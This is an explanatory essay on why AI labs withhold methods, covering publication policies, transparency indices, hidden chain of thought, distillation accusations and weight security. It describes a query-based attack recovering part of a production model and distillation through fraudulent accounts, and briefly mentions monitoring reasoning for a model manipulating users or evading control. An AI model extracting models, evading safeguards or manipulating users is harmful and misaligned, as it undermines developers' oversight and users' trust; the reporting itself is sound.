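The lag has also varied over time. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing* found that open-weight models took more than a year to match GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. DeepSeek-R1 followed OpenAI's first reasoning model by only four months, though it did not fully catch up.

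Secrecy is only one possible influence on the four-month gap, so the figure does not show how long secrecy delays rivals. Open-weight developers may be behind because they have fewer chips, less money or less experience, and they would still lack these if every lab published its methods. Distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs, may narrow the gap by letting them learn from a closed model without knowing how its developer built it. The comparison also starts when a model becomes public, so it misses any time a lab spent using the model privately. To isolate the effect of secrecy, researchers would have to compare otherwise similar labs, some whose rivals published their methods and some whose rivals did not.

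### What a few months are worth

Even if secrecy accounts for part of the lag, it may benefit the company far more than it benefits safety. Suppose competitors take four months to match a lab's new model but would have taken two if the lab had published its method, and the lab earns an extra $300 million for each month its model goes unmatched. Keeping the method secret is then worth $600 million, or $1.8 billion a year if the lab does this with three models a year.

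Suppose the same model could help criminals attack hospitals' computers, and hospitals need 24 months to secure them. If the lab publishes its method, criminals can download an equivalent model after two months, and hospitals are exposed for 22 months. If the lab keeps the method secret, criminals have to wait four months, and hospitals are exposed for 20. Secrecy therefore shortens the exposure by 9 per cent and earns the lab $600 million.

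The result depends heavily on how long the defence takes. If hospitals could protect themselves in four months, secrecy would remove the danger entirely. A few months could also matter a great deal if a leading lab used them to finish testing a dangerous system, although a longer lead would not oblige it to do so. These numbers are hypothetical and show only that a lab can have a strong commercial reason to keep a secret that does little for safety, even when its safety argument is true.

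### Christiano's case for sharing capabilities

Paul Christiano, who led research on aligning language models at OpenAI and later founded the Alignment Research Center, thought some fears about speeding up AI had gone too far. In *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* (2023), he argued that telling people what existing AI systems can and cannot do "significantly reduces risks from powerful AI", even though it may attract more investment. He focused especially on agents, programs in which a language model carries out a task over many steps.

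He wanted evaluators to share their tests, the results and detailed descriptions of agents' strengths and weaknesses. He was even willing to share small improvements in how to build an agent when they were hard to separate from the results. His centre's evaluation team had just described its tests of GPT-4 and Claude without publishing transcripts or details of the agents. He thought the team should eventually be much more open.

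In the discussion of his post, Christiano gave two reasons and said that "either one is sufficient to carry the day". The first is that a better understanding of AI's capabilities is valuable in itself, since people can't prepare for abilities they don't know about. The second is that better agents might not be bad for safety. If an agent divides its work into steps that people can understand, people can check those steps, which would be much harder with a single model that had learned to do the whole task internally.

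Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, disputed the second reason. He expected labs to train agents directly on long, complicated tasks, which would make the agents more capable but harder to inspect. Christiano guessed that such training would make only a marginal difference. Since then, labs have made large gains by using reinforcement learning to train models that reason at length, which supports Habryka's forecast about training. But the models still write out much of their reasoning, which people can still check.

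Habryka nevertheless agreed that sharing information about capabilities was probably good overall. Another commenter also accepted the argument about understanding but doubted the one about agents. A third suggested considering what people would do anyway. If hobbyists are about to build a dangerous agent, testing a similar one first under controlled conditions adds little risk, but building a much better one that nobody else would have tried is harder to justify.

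Under Christiano's argument, a lab can demonstrate what its models do without publishing how it trains them. But a demonstration can speed up competitors too, as GPT-3's did, so his position depends on whether the gain in public understanding outweighs that effect. Cottier's six-month estimate gives some idea of the speedup in one case, but nobody has a comparable estimate of the benefit to public understanding.

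### Unpublished safety research

By 2025 some AI safety researchers were complaining that labs also kept useful safety work to themselves. Calvin French-Owen, a former OpenAI employee, wrote in July that much of the company's safety work remained unpublished. A former policy researcher there said it had become harder to get approval to publish, particularly for papers that identified a problem without offering a solution. Researchers at Anthropic described having more freedom to publish, but they also weighed the value of each paper against the time it would take to write.

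Critics were confident that labs withheld some safety research but much less sure why. A lab might want to advertise its model as safer than a rival's, avoid bad publicity or keep regulators from learning about a problem. But the critics thought that ordinary reasons probably explained most of the withholding. Writing a paper takes researchers away from other work, and many results are too minor to be worth the effort.

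Labs probably have a stronger commercial motive to withhold some kinds of safety research than others. Customers will pay for a model that doesn't delete their files, so a lab has reason not to publish a technique that prevents such errors. A small reduction in the risk of human extinction is a poor selling point because it benefits everyone, whichever lab they buy from. But the same technique can serve both purposes. For example, a method for detecting unauthorised actions can catch everyday mistakes as well as early signs of a model evading control.

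Whatever a lab's motive for withholding safety research, other labs may waste time repeating the work or build stronger models without the protection. Secrecy is easier to defend when a paper would teach people to bypass safeguards, or when a safety technique would also make models more capable, as training on human feedback did. Labs could share such work with one another without publishing it. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has arranged an agreement among its members to exchange safety information, but the full text is not public, so outsiders can't tell how much it requires the labs to share.

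## 2023 to 2025: Leading labs stop publishing their methods

Cottier found that before 2023, labs that kept their weights private still usually explained how they had built their language models. OpenAI stopped doing this for its strongest models in March 2023, when it announced GPT-4. Google was tightening its rules on publishing papers at about the same time.

### What the GPT-4 report left out

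The paper that introduced GPT-3, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), has a table of settings that another lab could copy. It covers eight sizes of the model and gives the number of layers in each, the amount of text in each training step and the learning rate. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) has nothing similar. (A token, the unit in which labs count training text, is a word or part of a word.)

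| Detail | GPT-3 paper, 2020 | GPT-4 report, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 175 billion | Withheld |
| Layers | 96 | Withheld |
| Amount of training text | 300 billion tokens | Withheld |
| Learning rate and batch size | Given for all eight sizes | Withheld |
| Training data | A section on the data | "Publicly available" and licensed data, with no list |

The GPT-4 report discloses that the model is a Transformer, the design behind most language models, and that OpenAI refined it with human feedback. It gives no further details about the architecture, hardware, computing power, data or training method. OpenAI cited "the competitive landscape and the safety implications" of large models as its reasons. It planned to share more details with outside parties who could advise it on how to weigh competition and safety against the scientific value of openness.

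Details such as the number of layers in GPT-4 help only organisations that can afford to train a similar model. They don't help a criminal who wants GPT-4 to write phishing emails, so ordinary misuse can't be the main safety concern. Withholding them protects the public mainly if some of the organisations able to use them would be careless. Those organisations were also OpenAI's competitors, so its safety and competitive reasons both supported withholding the same details.

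OpenAI shared much more about what GPT-4 could do. The model scored in around the top 10 per cent on a simulated bar exam, compared with around the bottom 10 per cent for its predecessor, GPT-3.5. OpenAI also described failures such as invented facts, published a long "system card" on risks such as disinformation and cyberattacks, and released its software for testing models. *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026) says the report's style, which presents test results, safety findings and limitations together, influenced the rest of the industry.

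The "GPT-4 Technical Report" partly disclosed how OpenAI predicted GPT-4's final loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computing. OpenAI fitted the equation *L*(*C*) = *aC*^*b* + *c*, where *C* is the computing used in training and *c* is the error that no amount of computing removes. But the report plotted *C* as a fraction of GPT-4's total, so readers can see that the prediction held without learning how much computing GPT-4 took. The result was still useful to a rival considering a much larger model, because it showed that small models could be used to predict a large model's loss.

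### "We were wrong"

The day after the announcement, a reporter asked Sutskever why OpenAI had changed its approach to sharing research. "We were wrong. Flat out, we were wrong," he replied, according to Vincent's *OpenAI co-founder on company's past approach to openly sharing research*. He argued that it makes no sense to open-source AGI if it is going to be extremely powerful. In 2016, however, he had privately defended openness to Musk as the right strategy for the time being.

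Sutskever said safety was "not yet as salient a reason as the competitive side". He said GPT-4 had taken nearly everyone at OpenAI a very long time to build, and many companies wanted to do the same. He expected safety to become more important once models were powerful enough that anyone could easily use them to do great harm. His ranking is good evidence of OpenAI's motives because a company that wanted to look responsible would have put safety first.

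The reporter had asked about research, but Sutskever answered about open-sourcing AI, which usually means releasing a model's code or weights. OpenAI could have published GPT-4's size and data sources while keeping the weights private, as it had done with GPT-3.

Some critics suspected a third reason, legal liability. Labs train their models on text from the internet, much of it probably under copyright, and artists were already suing the makers of image generators. Sutskever told Vincent that "training data is technology" and that OpenAI withheld details about it for much the same reason it withheld the number of parameters. He didn't reply when asked whether OpenAI could rule out pirated material in its data. Nobody has shown that fear of lawsuits drove the decision, but withholding details about training data would help protect a company from lawsuits regardless of its beliefs about AGI.

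Ben Schmidt of Nomic AI objected that people can't judge where a model will fail unless they know what data it was trained on. He compared such a model to a self-driving car that might never have been trained on snow. Sutskever agreed that there was "merit" in having more people study these models, and said OpenAI gave some academic institutions access to do so. Jess Whittlestone, who had proposed formal publication procedures after GPT-2, thought OpenAI's reasons were good but worried about the concentration of power. She did not think individual companies should make these decisions and wanted independent third parties involved.

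### Google puts products before papers

Google had particular reason to regret publishing its research, because OpenAI built its GPT models on the Transformer, which Google researchers had published in 2017. In TIME's *DeepMind’s CEO Helped Take AI Mainstream. Now He’s Urging Caution* (January 2023), Hassabis complained about "people who are reading but not contributing to that information base", and he included nation states among them.

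The next month Jeff Dean, the head of AI at Google, told his research staff at a meeting that they could share papers only after Google had turned the work into products. He said OpenAI had kept up with Google by reading its papers. Until then, Dean had run his department like a university, and it had published nearly 500 studies since 2019. The Washington Post learned about the change from two unnamed people who knew about the meeting, and Slashdot's *Google Shared AI Knowledge With the World* reproduces part of the Post's account.

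Dean reportedly attributed the new rule to competition from OpenAI. In April Google merged his Brain team with DeepMind and put Hassabis in charge. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, said the merger would "significantly accelerate our progress in AI", Alba and Love (2023) reported. Although Pichai also warned on television that month that AI could do a lot of harm, Google probably would not have promoted the merger this way if it feared faster progress.

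Two years later the Financial Times reported stricter publication rules at the merged lab, Google DeepMind, citing seven current and former DeepMind scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). Researchers now needed several approvals to publish, and the lab could hold certain papers for six months, according to the summary of the report in *Google’s DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025). Xataka On's *A Google Innovation Was Crucial for the GPT Models* reprinted one researcher's remark: "I cannot imagine us putting out the Transformer paper for general use now".

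DeepMind reportedly blocked some papers entirely. ITdaily's *Gemini Above All* says these included papers with sensitive information about Gemini, Google's main family of models, and papers in which Gemini compared badly with competitors. DeepMind also stopped some papers about vulnerabilities in other companies' models, to avoid seeming hostile. Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* specifically mentions OpenAI's models.

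Only the first of these has much to do with protecting methods. A rival could use a Gemini training technique, but it learns little about building models from a paper in which Gemini does badly on a test. Withholding that paper protects Google's reputation and leaves customers worse informed. A paper about a flaw in someone else's model might help attackers, which would justify delaying it until the other company had fixed the flaw, but the scientists didn't give that reason. Ezell and Bucknall's *Harmful Information Management Practices in Frontier AI Development* warns that AI companies may have incentives to conceal or distort evidence of risk, drawing on the history of the tobacco, pharmaceutical and chemical industries.

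Most of the detail about Google's rules comes from people who did not give their names.

| Claim | Who made it |
|---|---|
| Papers must wait until the work is in a product (2023) | Two unnamed people |
| Some papers wait six months and need several approvals (2025) | Unnamed current and former scientists |
| The lab blocked papers that embarrassed Google or its rivals (2025) | Unnamed current and former scientists |
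| DeepMind changed its publication policy but still shares a lot of research (2025) | DeepMind |
| Commercial pressure keeps DeepMind from sharing some research as openly (2026) | Hassabis |

In January 2026, Hassabis confirmed in Albergotti's *Google DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress* (2026) that because of commercial pressure "some of those things can't be shared quite as openly anymore", which he called a shame but understandable. The interview also presents the retreat from open research as one reason AI progress has slowed, and Hassabis said the slower pace might be good. If secrecy does slow progress, commercial pressure has produced some of the delay that Sutskever and Bostrom had wanted for safety. But people at top labs usually tell Albergotti that secrecy makes no difference to progress, because researchers change employers so often that their work might as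 well be public.

Publishing also mattered to the careers of DeepMind's scientists. One told the Financial Times that a ban on publication is "a career killer for a researcher", and some left because of it. A lab that restricts papers to protect its methods may therefore lose the people who know those methods.

### Measuring transparency

*The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023), by researchers at Stanford and other universities, compares a wider group of companies, including OpenAI and Google, on what they disclose about their foundation models, which are large general-purpose models that others can adapt. A company gets one point for each of 100 questions it answers adequately. The questions cover the data, labour and computing that went into a model, the model's abilities and risks, and how people use it.

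| Edition | Companies | Average score | Top score | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 | Researchers collected public information |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 | Companies submitted reports, which could include new disclosures |
| December 2025 | 13 | 41 | 95 | New questions, stricter criteria, first Chinese companies |

Changes in method explain part of the rise and later fall in these averages. For *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024), researchers asked companies directly for information, and the companies that had also taken part in 2023 improved their scores partly by answering. On average, companies disclosed new information on about 17 of the 100 questions. Some of these disclosures were simple clarifications, such as a statement that the company used no human labour to create its training data.

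The 2025 edition of Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* changed the questions and set a higher bar for several of them. Stanford University (2025) noted these changes when it reported the fall in the average score. The researchers also had to collect the information themselves for six of the 13 companies, including Mistral and Anthropic, which had both submitted reports in 2024. Mistral's score fell by 37 points and Anthropic's by 5. Companies that write their own reports score considerably higher, so some of Mistral's fall may reflect less effort on the index rather than a change in what the company tells the public.

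The companies' order within each edition is better evidence, since a stricter test would not necessarily change it. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) compared the six companies that appeared in all three editions. Among these six, Meta fell from first in 2023 to last in 2025, and OpenAI fell from second to fifth. From 2024 to 2025, Meta's score halved, falling 29 points, while OpenAI's fell by 14, Google's by 6 and Amazon's by 2. Some companies also stopped disclosing information they had previously published. AI21 Labs, one of the highest scorers, published its training compute and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025.

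Companies were most secretive about their training data, their computing power, and the use and effects of their models. They usually published test results, but often without enough detail for outsiders to repeat the tests, and none adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the test questions. GPT-4's report had similarly included much more about the model's performance than about how it was made.

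Safety reporting also slipped. Fortune (2025) reported in April that Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card, which summarizes a model's tests and limitations, although it appeared to have promised governments one. OpenAI had published the equivalent document for its Deep Research tool weeks after launch, and critics found Meta's report on Llama 4 too short and vague. The commercial value of training methods is a poor excuse for publishing model cards late.

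The index is less useful for judging how much a competitor could learn. Only one of its 100 questions is about whether the company has released its weights, and one is about training code. Wan and colleagues gave DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba an average of just 30, although all three had released the weights of powerful models. A company can gain as many points by publishing its rules for users and its whistleblowing policy as by releasing its weights and training code, though the weights would be much more useful to anyone building a rival model.

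### Why followers publish and leaders don't

Publishing helps a lab commercially by attracting researchers, and it can also set a standard. If thousands of programmers build tools for one lab's model, that lab gets the improvements for free, and its competitors have to persuade those programmers to switch. The main drawback is that rivals can copy the work, which hurts labs with a large business to lose the most.

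Suppose that publishing a training method would bring any lab $200 million in better recruits, free improvements and new users, but cost it 10 per cent of its AI revenue because competitors would copy the method. A lab with $10 billion in AI revenue would lose $1 billion and should keep the method secret, while a lab with $500 million would lose $50 million and should publish. A lab with $2 billion would break even. These figures are invented, but they show how two companies with identical views on safety could choose opposite policies without considering misuse or AGI.

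A company that makes its money elsewhere has even less to lose by sharing its work. Cottier found that Nvidia published training code and sold more chips. Companies can also sell their strongest models and give others away to attract developers. Google does this with its closed Gemini models and open-weight Gemma models, the latter of which had passed 900 million downloads according to Google's *The next chapter of our AI momentum*.

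These incentives suggest an alternative to the explanation Sutskever gave Musk in 2016. The market-position hypothesis is that a lab's openness depends on how much it would lose commercially by sharing, not on how close it is to AGI. It predicts that labs will stop sharing when they have something valuable that competitors lack, that labs trying to catch up will keep sharing even as their models become more powerful, and that a lab will open up again if a free competitor threatens it.

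OpenAI supplied some evidence for the last prediction. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that could reason at length. Within two weeks, when asked whether OpenAI would publish more of its research, Altman said that the company was "on the wrong side of history" about being open, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman says OpenAI is ‘on the wrong side of history’* (2025). That August OpenAI released two open-weight language models, its first since GPT-2. The same week it launched GPT-5, which it kept closed. Sutskever had predicted in 2023 that within a few years everyone would find it obvious that open-sourcing AI was unwise, but by 2025 his former company had moved slightly toward openness, even though AI had become more capable.

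### Meta closes and Chinese labs stay open

Meta at first behaved as the hypothesis predicts. In early 2023 it was behind OpenAI and made its money from advertising. A few weeks before GPT-4 came out, it offered its LLaMA model to researchers, and the weights leaked online. Meta then released the weights of later versions itself. In July 2024 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said that giving models away did not undercut Meta's revenue the way it would for a company that depended on selling access to them.

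A year later Zuckerberg wrote that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be careful about what it open-sourced. In April 2026 Meta replaced Llama with a closed model, Muse Spark (Axios, 2026, *Meta debuts Muse Spark, first AI model under Alexandr Wang*). But in August it released the weights of another model, Muse Glimmer, and Zuckerberg called for lower US barriers to open models, according to the Hindustan Times (2026).

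Meta's case doesn't fit the simplest form of the market-position hypothesis, which predicts that followers stay open, because Meta still trailed OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in April 2026. Meta may have closed because it expected to catch up or had begun to see its models as something to sell, but a hypothesis that can appeal to a company's expectations after the fact is hard to refute. Zuckerberg's safety explanation also has a problem, because Meta's transparency score had already halved while it was still releasing Llama's weights. Concern about misuse of the weights doesn't explain why a company would say less about the training data.

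Chinese labs fit the hypothesis better. DeepSeek's December 2024 technical report on its V3 model gives most of the figures that OpenAI withheld about GPT-4. It lists 671 billion parameters, 14.8 trillion training tokens and about 2.8 million GPU hours on Nvidia's H800 chips. DeepSeek also released the weights. Moonshot was still releasing weights in April 2026, when its Kimi K2.6 was a few months behind the best closed models. These companies started with fewer customers abroad than OpenAI or Google had. Open weights let a foreign business run a Chinese model on its own computers, without sending its data to China or depending on a company it doesn't know.

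Like Google, Alibaba releases some models openly and keeps others closed. It sells cloud computing, so it can profit when people run its free Qwen models, but in 2025 it kept its largest Max models closed. A wish to charge for its strongest models would explain this split, and so might a belief that only those models are dangerous, but a general belief in open science would not.

The Chinese labs also show that reaching a given level of ability doesn't make a lab secretive. By 2025 several of them had released models stronger than the GPT-4 of 2023, whose parameter count OpenAI had chosen to withhold. A defender of the safety explanation can answer that a model adds little risk if equally strong ones are already available. That would make it safe for a lab behind the frontier to publish, but such a lab also has little to lose commercially, for the same reason, so the safety and commercial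 explanations predict the same behaviour. Their predictions differ only when a lab's commercial interest and its safety concerns conflict.

Such conflicts are rare, and some of them count against the market-position hypothesis. Anthropic did not release Claude in 2022, when being first could have made the company famous, and MIRI made its research private although it had no product to protect. The evidence from IBM is less clear. IBM led the 2025 index with 95 points and did not lead the race for the most capable models, but xAI, which was also trying to catch up with OpenAI, scored 14. Wan and colleagues found that the three most transparent companies all sold mainly to businesses, whose demands for documentation may matter more than a company's position in the race.

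## 2024 to 2026: Protecting methods from copying and theft

The labs that stopped describing their methods still sold access to their models, and anyone who can use a model can learn something about how its developer built it. Customers can guess a model's size from how quickly it answers and how its price compares with others. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Nicholas Carlini and colleagues used ordinary queries to recover the whole final layer of two small OpenAI models for less than $20. They also worked out the width of GPT-3.5's layers, the kind of figure OpenAI had withheld about GPT-4. They did not publish the width, and they warned OpenAI, which changed its service.

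A model's answers are more useful to a rival than its dimensions, because the rival can train its own model on the answers. The answers became more valuable in 2024, when OpenAI built a model that wrote out its reasoning.

### Why OpenAI hid o1's reasoning

On 12 September 2024 OpenAI released an early version of o1, which writes a long text called a *chain of thought* before it answers. In this text it breaks a problem into steps, corrects its mistakes and tries another approach when one fails. According to OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), o1 solved 74 per cent of the problems on a qualifying exam for the US mathematical olympiad, compared with 12 per cent for the earlier GPT-4o.

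OpenAI explained that it had used large-scale reinforcement learning to teach o1 to reason, and that the model's accuracy kept rising with more training and more time to think. It did not publish the algorithm, and it showed users only a summary of the chain of thought. Rivals therefore learned which approach worked, but not how to implement it.

OpenAI said it had weighed user experience, competitive advantage and the option of monitoring the model. It wanted to be able to read the chain of thought for signs that a model was, for instance, manipulating a user. If it trained the model to make this text look acceptable, the text might no longer show what the model was doing. OpenAI therefore left the text unpolished and did not want users to see what it might contain.

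That is a good reason not to polish the chain of thought, but a weaker reason to hide it. OpenAI could have put a warning on the raw text, or shown it to outside safety researchers under an agreement. Competitive advantage is a reason to hide it from everyone. Customers had a simpler complaint, that OpenAI billed them for reasoning they couldn't see. The developer Simon Willison called this "frustrating" in *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models*.

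### What a rival can do with the text

To distil a model (the teacher), a developer sends it a large set of questions, discards the bad answers and trains another model (the student) to predict the rest token by token. If the student gives probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂, …, *p*ₙ to the tokens of one of the teacher's answers, training reduces the quantity

−(log *p*₁ + log *p*₂ + … + log *p*ₙ).

This is zero if the student predicted every token with certainty, and it grows as the student gives lower probability to the tokens the teacher chose. Because each token teaches the student a little, it can learn much more from reasoning text than from a bare answer. An answer on that olympiad exam is a whole number from 0 to 999, while the reasoning behind it can run to thousands of tokens.

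*OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O'Shei, 2026) reports that when OpenAI later tested how much summaries protect, student models trained on the exact reasoning did better in coding and defensive security than those trained on summaries. Hiding the exact reasoning therefore helps, but the visible output is still useful for training. In November 2024, two months after o1 appeared, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described selecting about 5,000 of its answers, translating them and using the resulting 10,750 examples to train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B. The case comes from The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, which carried a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese documents. The Shanghai researchers also warned that relying too much on distillation could stifle original work.

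### DeepSeek-R1

DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, four months after o1's debut. The R1 paper reported a score of 79.8 per cent on the 2024 olympiad exam, compared with 79.2 per cent for the version of o1 available by then.

The paper also described the training method. DeepSeek started from its V3 model and gave it mathematics and programming problems whose answers a simple program could check. The model wrote a group of answers to each problem. DeepSeek scored each answer by subtracting the group's average reward from the answer's reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation, then trained the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. If 4 out of 16 answers are right and each right answer earns one point, the right ones score about +1.7 and the wrong ones about −0.6. An experimental version trained only this way, without worked examples to imitate, went from 15.6 to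 71 per cent on the exam. For the final R1, DeepSeek added a few thousand worked examples at the start and further rounds of training.

DeepSeek released the weights under a licence that let anyone distil them, and it showed users the full chain of thought, but it kept its training data and code private. The R1 paper also contains some of the best public evidence of why OpenAI guarded o1's reasoning. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 47 per cent on the exam when DeepSeek trained it directly with reinforcement learning, and 72.6 per cent when DeepSeek trained it on R1's outputs instead.

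Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, conceded that DeepSeek had independently found some of the core ideas behind o1. But a lab can discover a method itself and still train on a competitor's outputs, and OpenAI said the same month that DeepSeek "may have improperly distilled" its models, according to Liu (2026), in *Are China's 'AI tigers' cheating?*. OpenAI repeated the accusation in a February 2026 memo to a committee of the US House of Representatives. Liu noted that DeepSeek had not publicly answered OpenAI, but DeepSeek's researchers had addressed the question in the version of the R1 paper that *Nature* published in September 2025. They acknowledged that the web pages in V3's training data included many answers written by OpenAI's models, but said they had not added such material on purpose.

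In September 2026, three US security agencies went further, with the NSA, CISA and FBI stating in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) that DeepSeek distilled American models to train R1 and V3. Yet their list of those models includes GPT-5, which came out seven months after R1, and leaves out o1. DeepSeek updated both R1 and V3 during 2025, so the list could fit later versions, but it can't explain how the first R1 caught up with o1. The agencies also called DeepSeek's reported training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it omits the cost of distilled data. DeepSeek had said the figure covered only the final training run.

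It is therefore well established that some OpenAI output reached DeepSeek's training data, but the public evidence doesn't show that DeepSeek deliberately used it for the original R1, or how much worse R1 would have been without it.

### Anthropic's accusations in 2026

On 23 February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and another Chinese company, MiniMax, of distilling Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reported more than 16 million exchanges, including over 13 million by MiniMax, 3.4 million by Moonshot and 150,000 by DeepSeek. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

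In June, Anthropic told US lawmakers that operators affiliated with Alibaba had made 28.8 million exchanges in about six weeks, Lawfare reported. By September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) had accused seven Chinese labs and given much larger figures for some of them.

| Lab | Period in 2026 | Exchanges claimed | Rough daily average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | 1.6 million |
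| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Zhipu (Z.AI) | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | 20,000 |

It gave no totals for MiniMax or SenseTime, which it said had bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude.

Some exchanges with Claude may not have been used for training. Anthropic said that Moonshot and DeepSeek had secretly passed some of their own customers' requests to Claude and shown the customers its replies, and that Alibaba had also used Claude to help build its research software. But a distiller may not need millions of exchanges. The Shanghai researchers used about 5,000 answers, and DeepSeek used about 800,000 samples to distill R1 into a range of smaller models. The 150,000 exchanges that Anthropic attributed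 to DeepSeek in February could therefore have been useful, but it isn't possible to tell how useful from the count alone.

Anthropic attributed the campaigns with "high confidence" using network addresses, account data and, in some cases, matching observations by other companies. Outsiders can't check most of this evidence. Anthropic also has an interest in the conclusion, since it sells the model and supports the export controls it said its findings justified.

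OpenAI made a more limited claim, reporting a campaign in July to extract "protected reasoning", which its *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* defines as a model's internal record of working through a task. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* counted 16,000 requests from more than 4,000 users. OpenAI linked people associated with Moonshot to the core of the campaign, but it wasn't sure that one group had run all of it, and it said the attempts had not necessarily succeeded.

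### Replies and countermeasures

None of the three labs that Anthropic accused in February had responded publicly when TechInformed covered the story. Moonshot later denied that distillation was behind its Kimi K3 model and credited changes to the architecture, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026). Alibaba did not respond to the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, in June. The newspaper's article, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), instead quoted Tian Feng, a former head of SenseTime's research institute. He called the accusations an attempt to "kick away the ladder" and said the whole industry uses distillation.

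Tian is right that the technique is ordinary. Anthropic calls it legitimate and says labs routinely distil their own models to make cheaper ones. It objects to companies using false accounts to train competing products on its models' outputs without permission. The Straits Times notes that distillation is not illegal, though OpenAI and Anthropic restrict it in their terms of use. Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data* points out that many people accuse the same American companies of training on other people's work without permission. This weakens the companies' moral complaint but doesn't affect whether distillation spreads dangerous abilities. Anthropic argues that it does, because a student model can acquire its teacher's skills without the teacher's safeguards.

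Chinese officials gave a similar defence when the US Commerce Department raised the matter in July. They said they were open to acting against theft of intellectual property but made no firm commitments, a US official told Reuters. That month Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, threatened sanctions and trade blacklisting. In September China rejected the claims and promised "countermeasures" if the United States used them to contain Chinese developers, according to Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026). By mid-October the US government had not blacklisted any of the open-weight developers over distillation, according to Zhou's *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (2026).

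China also began to protect its own methods. On 16 October its commerce ministry proposed export controls on 40 more technologies, many of them in AI, and required companies to register such exports in the meantime, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

The countermeasures may be having an effect. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reported that Zhipu missed its November target for its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, and that one unnamed source attributed this partly to better safeguards against distillation. The same source expected a new US rule on overseas computing, in force since 19 November, to cause further delay. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that blocking distillation mainly affects how labs refine existing models, whereas limits on computing affect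 the large training runs behind new ones.

If safeguards against distillation did delay Zhipu, distillation must have been saving it time. Sources disagree about how much distillation has helped Chinese labs in general. A US official called it the main reason they had narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters it was one of several factors, including engineering and better algorithms.

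### Weights and secrets

Distillers have to work through a lab's public service, but a spy or a disloyal employee could take the weights or the methods directly. In *Situational Awareness* (2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that algorithmic secrets mattered at least as much as weights and that labs were barely protecting them. OpenAI had dismissed him that spring and said it was for leaking. He said he had shared a harmless document and had also warned the board about weak security.

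His argument depends on how fast methods improve. He estimated that better algorithms make training about three times (10^0.5) as efficient every year. After *t* years, a lab that kept all its improvements secret would be 10^(0.5*t*) times as efficient as a rival that had made none, or 10 times after two years and 100 times after four. Stealing four years of secrets would therefore help the rival as much as a computing cluster 100 times larger. He thought labs were already discovering the key methods for AGI, so security that arrived in a few years would be too late to protect those methods, though still in time to protect the weights of AGI itself.

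The factor of 100 applies only if the rival discovers nothing. If it independently matches a share *f* of the progress, the gap after *t* years is 10^(0.5*t*(1 − *f*)). After four years, the gap is a factor of 10 if the rival makes half the progress, and about 3 if it makes three-quarters. DeepSeek's rapid progress suggests that *f* can be high, so Aschenbrenner's estimate is best read as an upper limit. Even a factor of 3 is expensive, though, when training runs cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

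Less than a week before his essay appeared, the research organisation RAND published *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Sella Nevo and colleagues. They identified 38 ways to steal weights and defined five security levels, each based on the kinds of attackers a lab could probably stop.

| Level | Attack it should withstand | Scale of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
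| SL2 | Professional, opportunistic hackers | One skilled person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten experts, several months, up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Ordinary operations by leading state agencies | 100 experts, a year, up to $10 million |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 experts, several years, up to $1 billion |

RAND thought that no lab could reach SL5 at the time, and that reaching it would probably require help from national security agencies.

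These levels apply to weights, which are easier to guard than methods because they make up a very large file. DeepSeek's V3 has 671 billion parameters, which take up at least 671 gigabytes at one byte each. If a lab allowed only one gigabyte a day to leave the computers that hold the weights, a thief would need almost two years to copy them out over the network. The central idea of R1 fits in one sentence, so an engineer can take it to a new job without copying anything, and may not remember which employer it came from.

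A good stolen method can also stay useful longer than stolen weights, because it can improve every model the thief trains afterwards. Weights give the thief only one finished model, which is out of date within months.

### Measures inside the labs

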